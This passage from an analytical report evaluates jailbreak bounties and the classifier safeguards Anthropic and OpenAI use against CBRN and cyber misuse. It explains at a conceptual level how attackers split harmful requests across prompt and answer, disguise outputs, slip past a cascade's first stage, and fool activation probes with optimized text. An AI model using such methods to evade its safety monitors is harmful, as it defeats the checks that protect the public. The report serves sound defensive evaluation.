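In the second row, an attacker either has a jailbreak that works fully at every step or has none. The average detail per step is the same as in the first row, but the safeguards' benefit nearly disappears. A universal jailbreak creates this kind of dependence between steps, so the paper's large reduction holds only while no such jailbreak is available. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that a universal jailbreak would be harmless.

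In the last two rows, the novice gets more tries at each step, with the same instructions each time. Three tries with the safeguards give the same chance of finishing as one try without them. This assumes that the novice notices each failure and has the means to repeat the step. In a real laboratory, the novice may not notice a failed step until much later, and repeating it takes materials and time.

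Anthropic has since tested how much a real jailbreak helps novices, in a small trial described in its May 2025 safeguards report. The company asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

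This is more direct evidence than the calculation was that an attacker who gets past a classifier can still get poor answers. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the participants only wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group at first, though Anthropic gave that group an extra day. The company warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade answers this much.

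### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Anthropic's newer chemical-weapons classifiers. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer passed. Anthropic offered no prize until February 5, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

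Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort, counting only people who passed at least one level. 13,960 people tried the demonstration, for a total of more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days. The Decoder (2025) reported that on February 9, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that one participant had passed them all, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end, four entrants had passed all eight levels. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who entered as a team, used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Another entrant's jailbreak was a borderline case, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last question. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak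 Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had won neither original prize.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that the successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. A strategy that had worked on earlier questions did not simply carry over to the next one. After passing seven levels, the entrants still needed at least three hours for the last. The sixth level took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

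The same report compares the jailbroken answers that passed with those of an unguarded model. Across the eight questions, the average jailbroken answers earned a total of 38.7 rubric points and the unguarded ones about 56, so the jailbroken answers had roughly 69% as much detail. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 points against 4.4. Entrants moved on as soon as they passed, as Anthropic notes, so the 69% doesn't show how much detail they could have obtained with more effort.

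The grader made few errors. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question, but most people ran it again. Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of all grading results. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short.

### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that the two systems were different. The newer classifiers covered only chemical weapons and refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype. An attacker has many more ways to disguise a request when a classifier has to let nearly all ordinary conversations through. The strong result in the paper's title, from thousands of hours of human testing, was for the prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be sold as a product.

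The rules also made the public challenge easier. Participants could consult the grader repeatedly, whereas the private bounty let them revise a report only once after learning which answers had passed. The successful entrants in the public challenge needed dozens of rounds for a single question. The pass marks were not much easier to reach. They averaged about 63% of the unguarded model's score, which is close to what half the score comes to when fractions are rounded up to whole points.

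The rewards probably mattered too. A participant in the private bounty who answered six questions had already earned something and might reasonably stop there, while the announced prizes in the public challenge went only to people who passed every level. The public challenge also drew far more people, so it was more likely to include someone with the right skills and enough patience.

Chance could account for some of the difference. If participants found universal jailbreaks at random, at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. A rate based on one success is very uncertain, and the two groups were not alike, but the difference between none and one is still only weak evidence that the prototype was more robust. It probably was more robust, given how much it refused.

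### What a bounty can establish

A single successful report proves that a weakness exists, but a bounty without one can't prove that there is none. If none of 183 people finds a universal jailbreak, up to 1.6% of similar people could still find one under the same conditions, at the usual 95% confidence level. The private bounty could therefore show only that universal jailbreaks of the prototype were hard to find.

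Mrinank Sharma, who leads Anthropic's safeguards research team, makes a similar point in remarks quoted by Communications of the ACM. He says that no system is perfect and that the aim is to make a jailbreak take enough work to deter many people. The 33 to 50 hours from the public challenge are more useful for judging that effort than the count of zero from the private one. But they measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, and once someone publishes it, the next person may need only minutes to use it.

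Some conditions make a bounty harder on the classifiers than real use. Participants know the questions, keep their access after hundreds of blocked attempts, and learn from a grader when they have a good answer. A novice building a weapon would have to judge each answer by acting on it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week of the public challenge, whereas in ordinary service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses.

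Other conditions of the bounties favored the classifiers. A real attacker can choose different questions, some of which may be easier to get answered, and has no reason to report a success. A participant could also keep a good jailbreak secret, for example to sell it for more than the prize. Both bounties tested single conversations with a chatbot on a fixed list of questions, so they provide little evidence about models that work as agents with tools and files.

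The participants were also volunteers working for modest prizes, and Anthropic had screened the private group for ethics. They are a reasonable substitute for the attackers Anthropic worries about most, people with basic scientific training and no special access, though they are probably better at jailbreaking than most such people. They are much less like a state, which could pay specialists to work on the problem for months and have its own scientists check the answers. Fifty hours is little more than a week's work for one employee. Anthropic's measures against model theft have a similar limit. Its report on activating the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 says they were aimed at non-state attackers.

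### The standing program

In May 2025 Anthropic began running bounties on classifiers that it had released or was about to release. The company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated CBRN classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in an invitation-only program that ended on May 18 (Anthropic, 2025). On May 22, it moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums.

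By then Anthropic was using bounties partly to learn of universal jailbreaks early. It also used slower classifiers that review past traffic and outside firms that watch forums and black markets. In its safeguards report, the company predicts that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It expects that it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. If a repair takes five days, the prediction allows for only one new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. Outsiders can't easily check whether the prediction has held.

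Old reports can also serve as training data. Anthropic tested jailbreak proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from the private bounty. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days. Because the later prompts came from the same bounty, the test measured performance on similar attacks.

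Anthropic also tested its biology classifiers for Opus 4 on successful attacks from the private bounty. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. This is some evidence that what Anthropic learned from one set of classifiers carried over to the next. It is weaker evidence that the new classifiers would hold up in another bounty, because the attackers had never seen these classifiers. Further testing before launch, including through the bounty, found several ways to extract restricted information. Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all of them and that most of the extracted answers were badly degraded.

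In May 2025 the standing program paid between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on the quality and breadth of the jailbreak. If a top-quality report takes 50 hours, the maximum works out to $520 an hour. Anthropic's help page *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (March 2026) gives a maximum of $35,000. The increase is consistent with jailbreaks becoming harder to find, but Anthropic may also have wanted to attract more people or outbid other buyers. In 2025 it said it might raise payments if universal jailbreaks turned out to be worth more elsewhere.

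Under the 2026 terms, accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. They try to get detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic alone decides the reward for each jailbreak. The company also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and sometimes to test classifiers before launch.

Every participant must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they took part, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Keeping working jailbreaks secret is sensible, because publishing them would help attackers. But keeping fixed ones secret means outside researchers can't use them to check whether a fix works or whether another company's system has the same weakness.

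## The second generation: cutting the cost of classification

Anthropic's first chemical-weapons classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model they guarded. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that covers CBRN weapons in general and costs 3.5% as much as the older design. The saving came partly from newer classifier models and partly from a cascade and a linear probe. They also report better protection, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the saving.

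### Why judging the prompt and the answer separately failed

The older design paired an input classifier with an output classifier, so attackers learned to divide the evidence of harm between the two. In a reconstruction attack, as Cunningham and colleagues call it, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material, and the model puts them together while answering. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance with substituted terms, metaphors or riddles.

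Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found attacks of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They discovered universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into innocent-looking parts, and developed another that encoded the harmful exchange. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to the encoding jailbreak, because patching only that exploit would have left the underlying weakness in place.

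These disguises also make the model's answers worse, which hurts the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with and without two such attacks. It got 74.2% right without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the milder attack and about 15% under the harsher one. The team found the difference between the attacks worrying, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage.

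### The exchange classifier

Anthropic's exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using everything that came before as context. The system keeps its earlier computations on the prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

Reading the prompt and response together helps against obfuscation because the prompt usually explains how the response is disguised. It also helps against reconstruction attacks, in which the pieces look harmless in the prompt. The model often reassembles them in a form that resembles a cipher, and Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to flag ciphers. The team therefore ran its standard input classifier on whole exchanges, without needing a special training method.

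Bounty participants then attacked both designs. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the paired classifiers in 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000, or about half as many per query. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half an unguarded model's rubric score.

Some of the exchange classifier's improvement may come from its larger model rather than from the context. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku for everything, while the paired system checked answers with a smaller internal model, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. Because of the larger model, the exchange classifier also needed about 50% more compute than the paired system it was meant to replace.

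### The two-stage cascade

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a cascade, a lightweight first-stage classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second-stage classifier. A mistaken flag from the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user, so the developer can use a weaker model there and set its threshold low.

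An earlier study by an overlapping team, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the average cost of checking an exchange as

C = c₁ + f · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total.

For the 2026 cascade, the team fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 for the second stage and used an internal model about a third as expensive for the first. They set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If c₂, the cost of the second stage, is 1, the cascade's total cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the second stage on all traffic.

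The first-stage classifier now accounted for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the cost, so eliminating the second stage's cost would have saved only another 23%. Cutting the total much further required a cheaper way to check every exchange.

A cascade also gives attackers a new target, because an exchange that gets a low score from the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that even a slightly worse first stage could help attackers a great deal. On their fixed test data, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the first stage passed harmless exchanges that the strong classifier would have wrongly blocked. They cautioned that this benefit might disappear once attackers tried to get past the first stage.

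### The linear probe

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. They encode much of what the model has worked out about the text so far, and the model computes them whether or not anyone is checking for misuse. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b, and p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

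Here ψ_t contains the activations at token t from all the layers, W contains the weights, and b is a constant. The sum z_t is called a logit, and σ converts it into p_t, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%.

The probe takes very little computing. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

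#### Smoothing over 16 tokens

A single token can produce a high logit by accident, which would be enough to stop the answer. During training, the team therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12. On its own, the last token would be classified as almost certainly harmful, but the average is (−60 + 12) / 16 = −3, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 5%. A high average requires signs of harm in many tokens close together.

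Averaging over too much text causes the opposite problem. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tried a probe that averaged over the whole prompt, and it did worse than their smallest separate classifier because the harmless text in a long prompt outweighed a short dangerous passage. In the later experiments, windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

In use, the system replaces this window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running average. The system then only has to store one number between tokens, instead of the previous logits in the window.

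#### The softmax-weighted loss

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same question about industrial chemistry, after which one moves on to chemical weapons and is labelled 1, while the other stays with industry and is labelled 0. Because the opening has identical activations but opposite labels, an ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate for it towards 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful.

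The team's solution was to give more weight to the positions where the probe's own score is high:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ).

Both sums run from token 16, the first with a full window, to the end of the exchange. BCE is binary cross-entropy, as in the first classifiers' loss, and y is the label. The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious position, while a very large one weights all positions equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

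The table shows the effect on two possible probes. Each exchange has four scored positions, two in the shared opening and two after it. Both probes give about 95% to the harmful ending of A and about 5% to the harmless ending of B, so they differ only in how they score the opening.

| Score on the shared opening | Total loss for A and B, equal weights | Total loss for A and B, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
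| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 1.60 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, training favors the probe that outputs 50%. The better probe has a larger loss because its 5% score on A's opening counts as a serious error against A's label. With softmax weights, each of those two positions has a weight of about 0.1%, and the better probe has a much smaller loss.

The weighting also increases the penalty for false alarms. If one of B's four positions jumps to 95% while the others stay at 5%, the loss for B is 0.80 with equal weights and 3.03 with softmax weights. Sharma and colleagues had used the cumulative maximum for the same purpose, but it let only the highest-scoring position affect training, whereas softmax weighting lets several positions do so at once. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, softmax weighting performed better than both the cumulative maximum and the gradual shift towards it.

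#### How well the probe worked

The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks had not been used in training. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped. The full probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the cascade's first-stage classifier and only slightly more than its second. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

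Real attackers would probably succeed more often than the 1.4% measured in the test. The test counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even if most of a harmful answer had already appeared. The attacks were also a fixed collection, so nobody had revised them in response to the probe's decisions.

### Why a probe and a classifier work better together

In the final system, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, the probe checks every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

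z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined logit above 0. A disguised attack gets 4 from the probe and −2 from the classifier, which alone would have let it through. The combined logit is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the system blocks it. A chemist's harmless question gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the system allows it.

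Averaging the two scores helps only if their errors differ. If the errors have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a variance of v(1 + ρ) / 2. With a correlation of 1, averaging doesn't reduce the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance by a quarter, and with no correlation, by half.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on their collection of attacks, scores from the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain and took more compute. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the weaker correlation probably arises because the probe reads the guarded model's activations instead of the text. That model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, so its activations may reveal the meaning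 even when a smaller model misses it in the text.

The team chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This probably matters little, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

In its summary of the work, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It tested a probe that detects instructions hidden in material the model reads. An attacker with full access to the model optimized a string of text to lower the probe's score. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100% to 47.5%. The same string barely affected a separate text classifier, whose catch rate fell from 62.5% to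 60%.

A determined attacker with enough access can fool a probe, but the same attack won't necessarily fool a classifier that reads the text. Anthropic's probe should be harder to attack than the one in the experiment, which read a single layer, and Anthropic's customers can't see Claude's activations.

The cascade gives up part of this advantage, though, because the classifier can correct the probe's mistakes only on exchanges that the probe escalates, about 5.5% of production traffic. If an attack keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, the classifier never checks it. The main protection is to set that threshold low, which means running the classifier more often. Anthropic seems to have done this, since escalating 5.5% of traffic cuts compute only about 18-fold, whereas on the fixed test data a probe-led cascade beat the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute.

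### What the savings consist of

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The compute figures below are relative to the paired classifiers, and the intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals for the published counts.

| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | Flag rate on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.0100–0.0320) |
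| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 (0.0011–0.0320) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.0029–0.0205) |
| Production system (probe and classifier) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.0281) |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The production system uses about 29 times less compute than the paired classifiers.

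The cost relative to the guarded model matters most for the product's price, but none of these figures gives it. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% extra computing if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is in line with the older figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for Sonnet 4.5, the model the system was built for, because it is cheaper to run than Opus 4.0.

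Updating the second-stage classifier with a newer base model and a more efficient pipeline cut compute use to a third, separately from any saving due to cascades or probes. The next table lists the steps separately. The values of 50 and 6.4 are calculated from the published ratios, and the others come directly from the paper.

| Step | Relative cost afterwards | Saving from this step |
|---|---|---|
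| Original exchange classifier | 150 | |
| Newer classifier model and pipeline | 50 | 3-fold |
| Cheap first stage added | 27.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Probe replaces the cheap first stage | 6.4 | 4.3-fold |
| Escalations fall from about 10% to 5.5% | 3.5 | 1.8-fold |

The published ratios are rounded and don't fit together exactly. The cascade's compute formula implies a 2.3-fold saving from the lightweight first stage, which would leave only about 2.3-fold for the newer model and pipeline. By either calculation, the design accounts for most of the total saving, a factor of at least 14.

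Other developers can copy a published design, which helps anyone who sees classifiers as infrastructure. They would still need access to the guarded model's activations. A developer can build a probe for its own model or for one with open weights, but a company selling safeguards for someone else's closed model can't.

When the old and new designs are set for the same refusal rate, refusals fall by about a third, much less than the 87% Anthropic reports. The 87% is the drop to 0.05% from 0.38%, the rate for Sharma and colleagues' original chemical-weapons classifiers. Those classifiers had a much looser limit on false positives, half a percentage point of extra refusals on WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their paired classifiers for a refusal rate of 0.1%. With that stricter setting, the old design flagged only 0.073% of real traffic, compared with 0.050% for the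 paired classifiers.

The production system also flagged more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade. These comparisons are rough because the systems guarded different models with different users. The 0.050% rate also comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic on Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The other rates come from each system's first week in use.

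### How strong the evidence of better protection is

The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the paired classifiers' rate of 0.0187. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time.

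Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each vulnerability as an independent event. A participant who finds one good attack can often find a related one, so the 13 vulnerabilities may come from fewer than 13 separate discoveries.

The evidence for exchange classification in general is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems use it, and together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the paired classifiers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about 4.5% of the time. The data can't show that adding the probe made the system more robust than exchange classification alone.

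Reportedly, nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system, but this may be due to chance. Participants found four universal jailbreaks of the paired classifiers, counting answers with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's. At the same rate per query, they would have found an average of 1.1 in the 198,000 attempts on the production system, and none about a third of the time.

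The campaigns also differed in ways that make the rates hard to compare. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading rubrics to practice on, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The practice material and larger reward probably helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems' results more impressive.

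Other changes worked in the opposite direction. Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to finish and submit an attack that answered six of the eight, even though such an attack still counts as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants also no longer used up credits with each query. If they sent more casual attempts as a result, vulnerabilities per query would fall even if the system were no harder to break.

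Time is a more natural measure of difficulty, but the times also come from few finds. The four universal jailbreaks of the paired classifiers took an average of 27 hours, by the participants' own estimates, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the one in the production system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. However, a system with one find will tend to have a longer minimum than a system with 13, because more finds give more chances of a quick one. The team treats these times as secondary because they depend heavily on how much testing each system received.

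In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none that matched an unguarded model's level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable success against the production system, but they don't say how hard outside experts had tried to break it.

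Access may explain some of the difference between experts and bounty participants. The government testers who worked with Anthropic in 2025 could practice on versions of Claude with some or all safeguards removed. They had documentation of the architecture and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. They also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Most criminals would have none of this access, but they could build a similar system.

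AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports similar results across developers. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The 1,736 hours of bounty work on the production system suggest that a universal jailbreak is hard for the bounty participants to find, but they are weak evidence that finding one has become harder.

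### Lessons from running the system

Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, as a serving error had in the private bounty. They therefore recommend testing the entire path from request to answer in every environment where the system runs. Testing the classifier alone would miss such bugs, because the system can fail to act on a correct score.

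The newer design has more steps where this kind of error can occur. The serving software has to pass the right activations to the probe, keep the running average, escalate at the right threshold, combine two scores and stop the answer in time. A mistake in any of these steps could leave some exchanges unguarded without an obvious fault.

Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular rounds of human red-teaming, because a classifier can overfit synthetic tests. Sample questions with grading rubrics helped participants see what kind of answer would count as dangerous and made their reports easier to evaluate.

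A probe also needs retraining for each model it guards, since its weights only work with that model's activations. Retraining takes fairly little data and computation. The team used about a quarter of its training data, and using more didn't improve the results. It also found that recomputing the activations during training was much faster than storing and loading them, and it could train several versions of the probe on the same activations at once. Anthropic was still using model-specific probes in June 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described one working alongside a classifier to block cyberattacks.

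## How OpenAI and Google built their production classifiers

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pair a classifier that uses little compute with a second that uses more, but they built theirs differently. OpenAI's second classifier is a reasoning model that sorts content into a policy's categories. Google DeepMind's researchers trained a probe on about 3,000 examples and compared it with language models following written instructions.

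### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for the user, in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI rated the model "High" for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards at that level. It later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

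OpenAI's policy for the agent divides biological content into three main categories. Weaponization covers help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers help that would let someone design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the goal is a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't directly help anyone do laboratory work.

A fast topic filter first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor classifies the model's response, and the category determines whether the user may see it. The system runs on all of the agent's traffic and scans user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

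The topic filter flags any question about biology, whereas the low-compute stage of Anthropic's cascade flags dangerous content. Adding an innocent purpose to a biology question shouldn't get it past the filter, because the question is still about biology. An attacker would have to hide the subject, for example by substituting terms. The drawback is that the filter also sends students' biology homework to the reasoning monitor.

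OpenAI published recall and precision for each part. Recall is the share of the target content that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| | Topic filter | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test data | Sample resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | Hard cases labeled by biology experts |
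| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

If a share b of all traffic is about biology, the topic filter's figures imply that it escalates b × 0.960 / 0.737, or about 1.3b, to the reasoning monitor. For example, if biology made up 2% of traffic, the monitor would process about 2.6% of all traffic.

The reasoning monitor's recall probably understates how it does on typical dangerous requests, because the test included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. Its precision is harder to interpret. If h is the share of test examples that are harmful,

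false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h).

This gives a false-positive rate of about 46% if half the examples were harmful and 15% if a quarter were, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of harmful examples. Both rates would apply only to hard cases. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate for ordinary traffic and didn't report how much computing the monitor uses. It said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content, and that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

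Outside testers found weaknesses in ChatGPT agent before its launch. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them all. AISI's testers could read the policy and the monitor's reasoning, which made the search easier. FAR.AI tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let attacks through some layers but not all. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

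### Changes up to GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Some work alongside the older topic filter, and a flag from either sends the conversation to the reasoning monitor. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model generates its answer. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. After a false alarm, the answer continues with only a short delay for the user.

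OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same design, which now covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the whole system's recall on difficult examples. Some of the examples came from real traffic and internal investigations, and others were synthetic, added to cover behavior OpenAI hadn't seen in use.

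| Recall, GPT-5.6 | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, the prompt and answer checks often miss the same conversations. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss about 1.3% of the dangerous biology conversations (12.3% × 10.3%) and 5.1% of the cybersecurity ones, but they missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers raised recall by less than one percentage point.

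SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got a much lower figure than OpenAI's 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Much of the difference between the SecureBio and OpenAI figures may come from the policies. OpenAI measured how well its system enforces OpenAI's own categories, whereas SecureBio chose for itself which prompts a model should refuse. A classifier can therefore have high recall under a policy that permits too much.

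GPT-6 Astra did better on SecureBio's high-risk prompts, refusing 82.9%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from about 1% to 4.7%. These results include the model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the monitor's effect.

The cybersecurity safeguards were easier to break. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. It again had access that real attackers lack, including feedback from the classifiers during testing. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability.

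OpenAI's automated red teaming, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours, also found that a jailbreak can leave a model's capabilities almost intact. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues studied made Claude's answers much worse, but developers can't count on every jailbreak doing so. With blocking turned on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes.

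Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. In its own search, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and it took steps to block them.

### The biology bounties

OpenAI (2025) opened its first biology bounty alongside ChatGPT agent. It invited vetted biology red-teamers and accepted applications from others. Participants had to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, got answers to all ten questions about biological and chemical threats. The first to succeed would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win $10,000.

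| Model | Testing began | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | | $50,000 |

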